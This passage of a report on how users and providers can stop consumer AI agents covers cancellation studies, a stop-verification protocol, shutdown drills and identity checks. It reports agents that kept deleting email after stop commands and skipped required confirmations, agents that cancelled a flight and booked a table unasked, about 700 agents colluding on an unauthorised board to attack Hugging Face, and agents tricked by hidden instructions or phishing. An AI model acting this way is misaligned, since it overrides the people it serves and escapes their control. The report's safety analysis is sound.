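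Khan found 13 public bug reports that directly describe these functions failing outside the laboratory. Two of them concern cancellation. In one, a LlamaIndex job ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. Most of the reports concern LangGraph, which has the largest public list of bugs. Khan treats the total as a minimum, since people who never notice that an action went through don't report it.

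Frameworks differ in the stop controls they offer. *Airlock* lists CrewAI as having no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and number of steps, so Khan presumably cancelled CrewAI runs with Python's own functions.

Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that every action must pass through before reaching the outside world. Because it sits outside the framework, it can hold an action during a pause and refuse it after a cancellation. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate in place, it let none of the actions through. However, it cannot stop actions from a tool that bypasses it. Meta's Sentinel similarly sits between Muse and the internet. Khan could not test closed services like Muse and Gemini Agent, so the results don't show whether they have the same faults.

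### Proving that an agent has stopped

A gate can block an agent's future actions, but Ana may also want to know that nothing is still running elsewhere. Zhu and Wang have designed a protocol that would establish this. It starts with the root of authority, the original permission from which all the agent's other permissions derive. For Ana, that is the consent she gave when she set up the agent. A central ledger stores this permission under a number, *e*.

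The first step, the cut, is a single operation in which the ledger retires number *e*, moves on to *e* + 1, and freezes a list of the services involved and the messages in transit between them. From then on, nobody can issue, pass on or enlarge a permission under the old number. The cut does not affect work the agent has already authorised, which may still be on its way to a shop.

Each service then installs a barrier, an entry in its own log after which it refuses every action that relies on the old permission. The service may have accepted some actions earlier, including in the moments between the cut and the barrier. It must provide a receipt for each of them. If *c* is the cut, *b* is the barrier at one service and *k* is an action that the service accepted under the old permission, the protocol requires that

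*c* comes before *b*, and *k* comes before *b*,

where the service's own log settles the order of *k* and *b*. The protocol never compares the clocks of two companies, which might disagree by more than the interval that matters.

Barriers alone can miss a message. One service may correctly report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a message, and another may correctly report that it has received nothing just before that message arrives. Every message therefore has a unique identifier, and three lists must match exactly: the messages that services sent under the old permission, the list that the ledger froze at the cut, and the messages with a recorded outcome. The possible outcomes are that a message reaches a listed job, meets a barrier or expires. Comparing only totals could miss errors because one missing message and one duplicate would cancel out.

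The protocol returns one of three verdicts. "Stopped" requires complete evidence from every service. The verdict is "not stopped" if there is evidence that a specific piece of work is still active, even if other evidence is missing. In all other cases, the verdict is "cannot be determined". The protocol never treats a service's failure to answer as success, however long it waits.

"Stopped" has a narrow meaning here. Suppose the shop in Ana's example installs its barrier at 12:02 and gives a receipt for the order it accepted at 11:55. The protocol could then declare her agent stopped, although the parcel will leave at 18:00. This guarantees that the shop can't accept anything new under the old permission, but it doesn't reverse what the shop has already accepted or erase what the agent has read.

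The protocol also covers work that several people have authorised. Suppose Ana and her partner Ben share an agent that buys groceries, and Ana withdraws her permission. Stopping everything she ever authorised would also end purchases that Ben wants, but leaving the agent alone would let it keep using her permission while appearing to rely on his. A purchase can therefore continue only if Ben's permission is enough on its own and the system makes a new decision to rely on it. Purchases that needed both of them to agree must stop.

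Zhu and Wang wrote a working version and ran it through 17 cases, all of which produced the outcomes they had specified beforehand. In two cases they only cancelled the task, and a late action went through even though the worker program had acknowledged the cancellation. The late action also went through in another case, where they made the cut without a barrier. Adding the barrier blocked the identical action. The barrier also worked after a restart and against a program that had loaded its records before the cut. A separately written checker gave the same result in all 17 cases and rejected 44 records that the researchers had falsified and resealed with matching digital fingerprints.

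In the tests, each "action" was an entry in a local file, with no real mailbox, shop or bank involved. The tests therefore show that the software follows its design and that the barrier, rather than lucky timing, stops the late action. They provide little evidence of how the protocol would perform among companies that have never agreed to use it.

The proof that a "stopped" verdict is always correct depends on nine assumptions. Five concern the protocol's own records, and a competent provider can meet them. Every new permission must go through the ledger, nobody can forge the ledger's records, and a retired permission never becomes valid again. The records must also survive crashes, and a switch from one person's permission to another's must happen in one step.

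The remaining four assumptions depend on other parties. Each connected service must be able to install a barrier and list what it accepted before the barrier. The list of services must be complete. The records must show which permission each piece of work relies on, and each message must have exactly one recorded outcome. The procedure is guaranteed to finish under two further assumptions, that every service eventually answers and that the remaining work is finite.

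An ordinary online shop meets none of these conditions when an agent uses its website. Like Resy with the Instinct agent, it receives only the customer's login, so the agent has no separate permission to put a barrier against. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service offers neither a complete list nor a barrier, nobody can always reach the right verdict from the remaining evidence, and the only safe answer is "cannot be determined". Ana would probably get that answer for most of the shops her agent uses. It would still be more useful than "agent stopped", particularly if the provider named the shops so that she could check her orders.

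### Revocation and permanent removal

South distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's current access, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and everything the identity entitles it to. After revocation alone, an agent may still be registered with other services and trusted by them. If the agent was compromised, that leaves a dormant threat.

South describes a full procedure for businesses. The company deletes the agent's identity from its central directory, which cancels the linked credentials, and then notifies every outside service so each can remove the agent from its access lists. Someone also has to transfer or shut down whatever the agent owned.

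South's account of consumer agents is much shorter. It describes permanent removal as "a matter of upholding user trust and privacy", which users start themselves, for instance by deleting a custom agent or revoking its permissions on the platform. This somewhat blurs the distinction between removing an agent and revoking its permissions, because revoking permissions can leave a registration behind. Ana also has no central directory that could notify her mailbox, her bank and a dozen shops.

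In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology-services company Concentrix advises businesses to deactivate an agent without fully removing it, and to archive its prompts and settings in case they need it back. He is thinking of an agent that a company replaces with a better one, whereas South is mainly worried about a compromised one. An owner can mostly address both concerns by keeping the agent's records but disabling its credentials and removing its registrations. Bourgault also recommends reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity before shutting it down. That review would be the easiest way for Ana to find out which shops have her card details.

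### Stand-down drills

An organisation can also test whether its stop command works. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. The article argues that agents should get no access to systems until they pass this drill.

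A shutdown drill has to cover agents working together, because testing them one at a time would miss work that one agent has delegated to another. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Stopping any one agent would have left the others running.

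Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* describes a drill for companies that run broadband networks. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and an unsent notification to a supplier. Halfway through, the company withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid and any delegated tasks ended. The agent's own control panel doesn't count as evidence. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* illustrates why with a hypothetical military supply system, whose screen confirms a stop while a second agent continues to redirect shipments through a separate service.

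A consumer provider could run such drills on test accounts and publish the results, including how long each kind of access lasted after the stop. A framework with every fault that Khan found would still pass a drill that withdraws permission while the agent is idle, so the provider would need to stop the agent at many points, especially just after it has called a tool. Real shops may also behave differently from simulated ones.

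Ana could try a crude version at home by asking her agent to schedule an email to her for an hour later and place a cheap order that she can cancel, then deactivating the agent. After an hour, she would check her inbox and the shop's website. If the email arrives, she'll know that deactivation doesn't cancel messages the mail service already holds and that she must delete those herself.

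## What happened when people tried to stop deployed agents

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, also tested her OpenClaw agent first, on a small "toy" inbox. It sorted that inbox well enough that she let it work on her real one, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which relays a TechCrunch report. In February 2026 she posted on X that the agent had started rapidly deleting her mail and that she couldn't stop it from her phone.

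### Stop messages that had no effect

Yue had told the agent to confirm with her before acting. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails without asking. It kept deleting them after she repeatedly told it to stop, so she ran to her Mac mini, the desktop computer it was running on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a screenshot in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

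The agent ignored both the instruction to ask first and the later commands to stop, possibly for different reasons. Yue believes it lost the first instruction through compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces the older parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer receives it. This would explain why the trial run went well, since the toy inbox may have been too small to trigger compaction.

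The compaction explanation comes from Yue, and nobody has confirmed it. CoClaw, an anonymous website, points out that no public source establishes where the instruction was lost or whether another instruction overrode it.

Compaction is a weaker explanation for the ignored stop commands, because they were among the newest messages in the session. Yue apparently typed them into the chat, where a message has an effect only if the software passes it to the model and the model complies. The software may have held her messages until it finished a batch of deletions, or the model may have received them and carried on. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model. Developers can make stop commands sent from a phone just as reliable by having the software act on them before the model sees them.

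Yue might also have stopped the deletions by revoking the agent's access through her mail service, which people can often do from a phone. The delay before this took effect would have depended on how the service checked access tokens.

The agent later wrote an apology that included the words "I violated it" and a promise that it wouldn't happen again. The apology is poor evidence about the cause, because a model can write a plausible confession without any record of why an earlier step went wrong. The promise has no effect in later sessions unless the software saves it as an instruction.

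The case rests on one user's posts and screenshots, so it cannot show how often OpenClaw ignores stop commands. Yue was also unusually well prepared, because she was close to the computer and knew which processes to kill. If she had been on a train, she would have needed remote access, which owners of such agents have to set up in advance.

### Email summaries after a user withdrew access

Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected her agent, Instinct, from her Google account at 11:00 one morning in August 2026, but at 14:00 she received a summary of her emails, according to Al Bayan. When she asked how it had made the summary, the agent replied that it had kept earlier messages to search later. The copies were unencrypted, Libero Quotidiano reports.

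Some evidence supports the agent's explanation here. *Incident 1675* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms maintained by a nonprofit, records that the Google connection was off and that the last email Instinct had stored predated the disconnection. The terms of service mentioned earlier also permitted this use of stored mail. The entry therefore describes the case as use of retained data, not as confirmed continued access to Vo's mailbox.

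The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar incident monitor, which labels some of its summaries as AI-generated. One of these, in *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), claims that Instinct "continued accessing inboxes after access was revoked". That would be a more serious fault, because Instinct could then have read Vo's new mail as well as her old mail. To fix it, the provider would have to repair its revocation process, whereas Vo's case called for deleting the copies.

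The company responded by changing its terms. If it keeps to the November privacy policy described earlier, a user in Vo's position should no longer receive such a summary. A user whose mailbox is not with Google might still receive one until she asks Instinct to delete what it has kept.

Katie Jacobs Stanton, an investor, disconnected her mail from Instinct after it sent an email in her name. Al Bayan reports that the email was harmless, but she had expected to see it before it went out. Disconnecting her mail could prevent Instinct from sending more emails, but it couldn't undo the one already sent.

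Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays two posts from X about costlier mistakes of this kind. In one, a user asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight, and it cancelled the flight. In the other, a man in Los Angeles paid a $200 cancellation fee for a restaurant table he had never authorised it to book. The accounts are unverified, but if they are accurate, a request for approval beforehand could have helped, while even a perfect stop button would not have, because the users had no reason to press it until the action was complete.

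### How Resy stopped an agent by stopping its owner

The investor whose Resy account was mentioned earlier had asked Instinct to get him a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, one of the hardest reservations to get in New York. He never asked anyone to stop the agent. He learned that Resy had stopped it when he tried to log in himself, according to Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent*, which cites CNN's report. Direct Message News calls Resy's action a temporary suspension, not a deactivation, which is consistent with the fact that Resy later reinstated him.

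Unlike Yue, Resy could stop the agent without relying on the agent, its software or its provider. But because Instinct logs in as its user, the block also kept the investor from booking his own tables. Instinct could still have tried a different booking site.

Hugging Face had an easier decision than Resy when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. *The Law of Stop* reports that Hugging Face's staff and security software stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A company can block an intruder without identifying it, but Resy was dealing with a customer it had reason to let back in.

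A website that could tell the agent from its owner could block the agent and leave the account open. Fingerprint sells a tool for this that labels visits it infers are from Instinct. In Fingerprint's own example, the identification has only "medium" confidence, so a site that relied on it would probably block some people by mistake and miss some agents.

Other businesses are now taking similar steps. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Resy has since banned bots outright. *Thanks to AI assistants, the internet is starting to look like* (Gazetteer SF, 2026) reports that eBay and other online businesses are writing policies to block agents, and that some users are finding ways around them. As more services do this, more users may lose accounts because of their agents.

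A user could even lose the account she uses to control the agent. Instinct has no app of its own, and people reach it by text message, WhatsApp or phone call. In October 2026, user Atharva Padhye said that WhatsApp had banned him right after he signed up for Instinct, with no way to appeal, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?*. The timing alone doesn't prove that Instinct was the reason. Either way, a user banned from WhatsApp would have to send a stop command by text or phone instead.

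A fault at the provider can also disrupt the messaging channel that users rely on to stop an agent. On 2 November, Instinct could not reply on WhatsApp for part of the morning. Its founder, Noah Shinn, blamed a configuration error that had interrupted payments to a supplier, and said the company had received the messages users sent during the outage. A user who typed "stop" during the outage would have received no answer and couldn't have known whether the agent had obeyed.

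### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic shut off two models for all their users because of a government order that applied only to some of those users. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, recounts the episode in *The Law of Stop*. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cybersecurity specialists and infrastructure companies. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with classifiers, programs that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and passed them to a weaker model.

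On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in law. The government has not published the order, so public knowledge of it comes mainly from Anthropic and the press.

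By 26 June the government was loosening its restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated method. Access returned on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The missing identity information made the shutdown much wider than the order required. The email address and perhaps payment card on a typical online account don't establish nationality. A user's internet connection gives a rough location, but the order would have covered a French citizen in Boston and not an American in Paris. Anthropic could be certain of complying only by cutting off everyone whose nationality it didn't know, including Americans.

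Anthropic could have limited the shutdown to foreign nationals only if it had already recorded each user's nationality, since it could hardly have collected everyone's passport details in 90 minutes. But keeping such records would require every user to hand over an identity document in case of an order that might never come.

The new classifier addressed the government's complaint about safeguards but didn't help Anthropic tell users apart. If the company still doesn't record nationality, a second order of this kind would presumably have the same effect.

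For a consumer agent, this kind of shutdown removes the model and leaves the rest in place. If Ana's agent had depended on Fable 5, its software could no longer have gotten the next step from the model. But its access tokens would have stayed valid, and the mail service would still have sent the email scheduled for 15:00. Her provider might also have switched the agent to another model the same afternoon.

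### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also looked for stops in a much larger set of cases, the AI Incident Database. As of May 2026, it contained 1,480 incidents from 2003 onwards. He used 80 to develop his questions and applied those questions to the other 1,400. For each incident, he asked whether an AI system was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

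Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each answered the questions without access to the other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had deposited in a research archive beforehand, but he wrote those rules after looking at the disagreements in a sample of 200 incidents. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. A stop had to interrupt harm in progress, so withdrawing a system afterwards did not count. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts the case as having no stop. He does count Microsoft's decision to take its chatbot Tay offline within a day, while it was still producing racist messages.

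Of the 241 incidents with a stop, 76 ended through a private decision such as Microsoft's, the most common kind. Government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops used a technical cutoff inside the system, the closest thing to a literal kill switch. None of these categories obviously fits a user who kills the processes on her own computer, as Yue did.

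In many of the incidents, nobody gave a stop command, so the 80 percent figure is not the rate at which stop commands fail. The database also tends to leave out successful stops, because it collects cases in which something went wrong. If Ana notices a strange order and pauses her agent before it pays, she has no reason to report it. Perez acknowledges this problem. The database accepts near misses, which reduces the bias somewhat, but it doesn't label them, so nobody knows how many it contains. It also favours recent and highly visible harms such as deepfakes.

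Perez judged that some kind of stop was feasible in every one of the 1,213 incidents. In 340 of the 972 without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require it or the technology did not yet exist. Which of these was missing depended heavily on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Incidents with no stop available | Authority missing | Technology missing |
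|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | 286 | 236 (83%) | 50 (17%) |
| Societal | 143 | 129 (90%) | 14 (10%) |
| Economic | 139 | 128 (92%) | 11 (8%) |
| Physical | 64 | 13 (20%) | 51 (80%) |

The top three rows depend partly on a choice Perez made in advance. When people spread deepfakes or other AI-generated material through online platforms, he treated the missing element as legal, because no law obliged anyone to remove the material effectively across borders. He also recorded that platforms cannot reliably screen such material before it appears. A reader who considers that the main obstacle would move many of these cases into the last column. The breakdown by harm was also exploratory, because he did not register it as a prediction.

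Using language models to classify the incidents adds further uncertainty. Claude and Codex gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two figures imply that the models would have agreed by chance in about 63 percent of incidents, because the answer was usually "no stop". On whether a stop was feasible, the models agreed in only 60 percent of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. Kappa can understate coders' reliability when most cases fall into one category, as they do here.

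Two models can also agree and both be wrong, especially when they read the same incomplete press reports. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed his coding of five. He chose difficult cases, so the error rate across all the incidents is probably lower than one in five. The overall result is more reliable than the finer distinctions. Perez decided most close cases against his own argument, and deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the share of incidents with no stop from 80 to about 86 percent.

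Perez also sorted the incidents by how independently the system acted. He called a system agentic if it pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision, and assistive if it helped a person decide. The numbers in the "Stopped" and "Available but unused" columns below are calculated from his published percentages and totals.

| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
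|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

In 47 agentic incidents, more than half of those that nobody stopped, someone had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 35, no stop was available, which fits Perez's emphasis that agentic systems mostly lacked the technology for one. The 47 cases fit Parnes's view that knowing when to stop a system is harder than building a way to stop it. The numbers are small, though, and the models had particular trouble judging how independent a system was. It can also be hard to tell an unused stop from a missing one.

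Few of the agentic incidents resemble Ana's situation. Of the 30 in which the technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents. Perez's data also end in May 2026, before Muse launched and before Instinct opened to more than a small group of testers.

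## Why email is weak proof of who is asking, and what stronger checks add

When Summer Yue stopped her OpenClaw agent, nobody had to check who she was, because she was standing at her own computer. Ana's provider must rely on a message alone. Suppose it handles deactivation the way many websites handle forgotten passwords. Ana sends a request from her usual address, the provider emails a six-digit code to that address, and she types the code into a web page. The provider then deactivates the agent and emails her a notice.

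This procedure shows only that someone can use Ana's mailbox. That could be Ana, her agent (which handles her mail), or anyone who has broken into the mailbox or taken control of the agent.

### What someone in Ana's mailbox could do

If Ana's former partner still knows her email password, he could easily request deactivation in her name, read the emailed code and delete the notice. She might not find out for days that the agent has stopped.

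An intruder could also block Ana's own request by changing the mailbox password, so that she never receives the code. Her agent could do the same without any tendency to resist shutdown. If she once told it to clear automated messages from her inbox, it might archive the code before she sees it. If the provider sends a confirmation link instead of a code, an agent that handles routine mail might click it, even when an impostor made the request.

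An intruder who can read Ana's email can forge a reactivation the same way as a stop. After she deactivates the agent at 12:00, the intruder can ask the provider to restore it and read the emailed code for that request too. The agent would come back with its memory and any access tokens nobody had revoked, so the intruder might be able to use her payment card as well as her email.

A fully stopped agent can't restore itself, but a leftover part of it might be able to. In the earlier example, a helper agent had a token for Ana's mailbox that worked until 12:58. If the helper was still running at 12:30, it could read a restoration code that arrived then. No consumer agent is known to have exploited this design weakness.

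Agents already collect codes from their users' email. One Instinct user's agent reportedly took a one-time code for Luma, an event-planning website, from his Gmail without asking him. Websites send such codes on the assumption that a person will read them and decide whether to enter them, but an agent that fetches a code on its own takes that decision away from the user.

An outsider might also get a code by deceiving the agent. Google warns that hidden instructions in a website or document could make Gemini Agent send a user's Gmail messages to an external service without the user knowing. SC Media reports that early testers of Instinct said it was easily phished, meaning that a deceptive message could trick it. If they are right, a thief might be able to get Ana's deactivation code without her password.

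### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by exploiting a faulty email check. The case is relevant to remote shutdown because a user who can't sign in has to recover her account before she can stop an agent, though nobody in this case was trying to stop one.

In March, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could reset passwords, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Hackers later claimed to have broken into accounts by asking the chatbot to change the email address on file, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Around the same time, the accounts of the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Obama White House, the latter inactive, were taken over.

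Meta explained the fault in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. Someone locked out of an account could ask the support tool to email them a password reset link. The system should have checked that the address they gave matched the one on the account, but a bug caused it to send the link to any address. The attacker could then choose a new password. According to Meta, this was enough to log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a code from a phone, as well as the password.

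Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Attackers probably took over somewhat fewer accounts, since Meta's letter describes its Nebraska count as an upper bound that may include owners who reset their own passwords.

Accounts of the incident differ on how much protection a second factor gave. If Meta's account is right, Ana could have protected herself by turning one on. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication entirely, which would mean the recovery process went around it. Meta had access to its own records, but it also had an interest in making the fault look limited.

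People also disagree about how far the chatbot was to blame. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, argues that such chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for account recovery. In his view, Meta could block one way of deceiving the chatbot, but many others would remain. Meta says in its letter that the tool worked as intended and that the bug was in a separate part of the code. If so, an ordinary web form connected to the same code could have sent the same links.

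The Decoder suggests requiring confirmation through the original email address or a device the owner has already verified before resetting a password, which would help under either explanation. This has to be a fixed rule in the software so that nobody can talk the chatbot out of it. Ana would need the device check, because confirmation by email would not stop her agent or an intruder in her mailbox.

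Meta also seems to have relied on other weak signs of ownership. According to MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), the system appeared to check whether a request came from a familiar location. Attackers used a VPN, which can hide a connection's real location, to appear to be in the right region. Meta also asked some users for a selfie. The Decoder reports second-hand, from a website called The CyberSec Guru, that attackers got past this check with AI-generated videos based on the victims' public photos. Meta's letter doesn't mention selfies.

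Some owners also had trouble getting their accounts back. The Decoder reports that affected users couldn't reach a person through the regular support channels, and that a manual review takes days. If stopping an agent required a process like this, an impostor could get through in minutes while the real owner waited in a queue with her agent still running.

### What the US standard says about email and separate channels

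The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets rules for identity checks in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). Federal agencies have to follow them. Most consumer AI companies don't have to, but the guidelines provide a detailed standard for judging their procedures.

NIST forbids the use of email for out-of-band authentication, which means confirming a login through a second channel. It gives three reasons:

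- An attacker may need only a password to get into a mailbox.
- Someone may intercept a message on its way or on a mail server along the route.
- An attacker may redirect mail by tampering with the system that translates internet names into addresses.

All of these involve outsiders. A consumer agent is an insider because the user has deliberately given it access to the mailbox, so even a well-protected mailbox would not work as a separate channel.

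The ban on emailed login codes has two exceptions. A company can still email a code to check that an address works, or a recovery code to someone who can no longer sign in. The second exception matters for shutdown because a user who has lost her phone may depend on account recovery. A provider could comply with the ban and still send a recovery code to the mailbox that the agent reads.

NIST's test for whether a channel is separate suits agents better. It allows two channels to end on the same device if the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. Ana could therefore use the agent's app and receive a text message on the same phone. But if she ran OpenClaw on a computer that also displayed her text messages, the agent could read both channels, so they would no longer be separate.

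The phrase "without the user's participation" does not rule out an agent getting the code from the user. If Instinct asks for a login code and the user sends it, as Fingerprint describes, the user has participated, so the two channels remain formally separate even though the agent now has the code. A provider could reduce this risk by stating in the message that the code deactivates or restores an agent and that the user should never share it with an agent.

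### Levels of authentication

NIST grades authentication in three authenticator assurance levels (AALs). The levels are based on factors, which are kinds of proof: something a person knows (a password), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint).

| Level | Confidence that the person controls the account's credentials | What the person must present | Recommended time before signing in again |
|---|---|---|---|
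| AAL1 | Basic | One factor, such as a password | 30 days |
| AAL2 | High | Two different factors, such as a password and a code from a phone app | 24 hours, or 1 hour without activity |
| AAL3 | Very high | A cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device, plus a password, PIN or biometric | 12 hours, or 15 minutes without activity |

The time limits matter because a strong login protects an account only until the user signs in. While the browser stays signed in, a program that controls it can do whatever the website allows. Suppose Ana had her agent sign in to its provider's website to check a bill. Under the AAL1 limit, the agent's browser could stay signed in for 30 days. Anyone who hijacked the agent in that time might be able to delete it without another check. The provider can prevent this by requiring a fresh login, on a device the agent doesn't control, before it accepts a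 request to delete or restore an agent.

A provider may treat an unusual location as a warning sign, but NIST doesn't let signs of this kind replace a factor at any level. Under that rule, a familiar location could not have counted as proof that someone owned an Instagram account.

NIST also doesn't accept a face or fingerprint on its own for logging in. The user has to present it together with a physical device or use it to unlock one. NIST tells providers not to ask users to set up security questions, such as the name of a first pet, when they choose a password. Ana's former partner probably knows her first pet's name, and an agent with ten years of her mail could probably find it.

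### Which checks an agent, a thief or a forger could defeat

Besides codes, a provider can use passkeys, which are pairs of linked cryptographic keys. When Ana sets one up, her phone creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it gives to the provider. When she signs in, the provider sends her phone a random number. She unlocks the phone, which signs the number with the private key, and the provider checks the signature with the public key. The number changes each time, so a thief can't reuse an old signature. The phone also ties the passkey to the provider's real web address, so a fake website can't use it.

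A security key is a small physical device that works the same way but is designed never to release its private key. Users generally have to touch it to approve a login.

The table compares seven methods by how they work. It doesn't show how often attacks succeed, which also depends on how carefully a company sets up each method. In the table, the agent runs in the cloud and can use Ana's mailbox. The thief is somewhere else and doesn't have her phone.

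| Method | Ana's agent | A remote thief | A forger of documents or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email code | Can read it | Can read it after breaking into the mailbox | Could try to recover the mailbox with a false identity |
| Text message | Can't read it unless Ana passes it on or the agent can see her messages | Could trick Ana into revealing it or take over her number | Could try to persuade the phone company to move her number |
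| App prompt with an "approve" button | Can't approve it unless it controls her phone | Could send prompts until she approves one | Gains little from forgery |
| Passkey | Can't use it unless it can unlock the device or password manager that stores it | Can't obtain it with a fake website, but might take over the account that copies it between devices | Could try to get around it through account recovery |
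| Security key | Can't touch it | Would need to steal it | Could try to get around it through account recovery |
| Remote selfie check | Can't show a live face, but her mail may contain photos and passport scans | Would need convincing fake video | May defeat it with generated video |
| In-person check | Can't attend | Would have to come or send someone | Would need a convincing document and a matching face |

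Text messages are better than email for Ana because her cloud agent doesn't normally receive them. But NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* restricts the use of phone calls and text messages for authentication. Before sending a code, companies should look for signs that someone has taken over the number, such as a recent SIM card change or a transfer to another phone company. They also have to offer an alternative, since some people have no mobile coverage.

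If verification codes appear on the lock screen, a thief may not need to unlock a stolen phone to use them. NIST therefore recommends that a locked phone show that a code has arrived but not the code itself. It also requires codes sent through a second channel to expire within 10 minutes and work only once, which limits what someone can do with a code they find later.

NIST no longer accepts login prompts that the user only has to approve, even if they also show a number to compare. Attackers have sent people repeated requests until they approved one to make the requests stop. The user must now transfer a code from one device to the other, for example by typing a number from the login page into the phone app. This makes it harder to approve a request she didn't start, and prevents her from deactivating or restoring her agent with a single careless tap.

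Passkeys and security keys protect against fake websites, unlike the code-based methods. They differ mainly in what happens when Ana loses her phone. Many services copy passkeys between a user's devices through an online account, so she could recover hers by signing in to that account on a new phone. But this requires a private key that can leave the device, so NIST bars such passkeys from AAL3. The private key on a security key is harder to steal, but Ana can't use the security key either if someone has stolen the handbag it was in.

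Selfie checks avoid this problem because Ana always has her face with her. But the Instagram reports suggest they may also be the method most exposed to advances in AI video. A forger can hold a false image up to the camera or feed generated video straight into the software as if it came from the camera. NIST requires companies to guard against such manipulation when they record video identity checks. During a live check, the applicant must also stay in view of a trained staff member throughout. A live check is harder to fool than an automatic selfie check, but the company still doesn't control the camera.

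Adding a strong identity check does little if the provider still accepts a weaker one. If Ana can restore her agent with either a security key or an emailed code, an intruder will choose the email. Support staff and chatbots that can override the normal check give an intruder other ways in. But accepting several kinds of proof also makes Ana more likely to succeed when she needs to stop her agent. How many kinds the provider should accept for each type of request depends on how much harm a mistake would cause.

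### Recovery codes and trusted contacts

If Ana loses her phone, she may lose access to text messages, app prompts and her passkey at once. Three methods that depend on the same phone therefore give her little more protection against a failed stop than one. NIST says companies should encourage users to keep at least two separate means of authentication, such as a phone app and a list of recovery codes.

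A recovery code is a random secret that the provider gives the user in advance to print or write down, and accepts only once. Ana could read hers to the provider's support staff from a stranger's phone, without access to her mailbox or her own phone. The provider stores only a scrambled version of the code. It can check what she reads out against that version, but someone who steals the records can't read the code directly from them.

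Ana's backup codes are only as safe as the place where she keeps them. Under NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, guidance for an earlier edition of its standard, people would normally keep backup codes in a locked container at home, and companies shouldn't email them. The current edition lets companies deliver codes in person, by post or during an online session protected at AAL2 or higher. If Ana photographs her codes and saves the picture where her agent can open it, they no longer prove that she is the one asking. Codes locked away at home may be useless if she loses her phone abroad.

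Recovery codes don't protect against phishing. Someone who phones Ana and claims to work for the provider could ask her to read one out. This would be especially dangerous during a real emergency, when she expects the provider to call.

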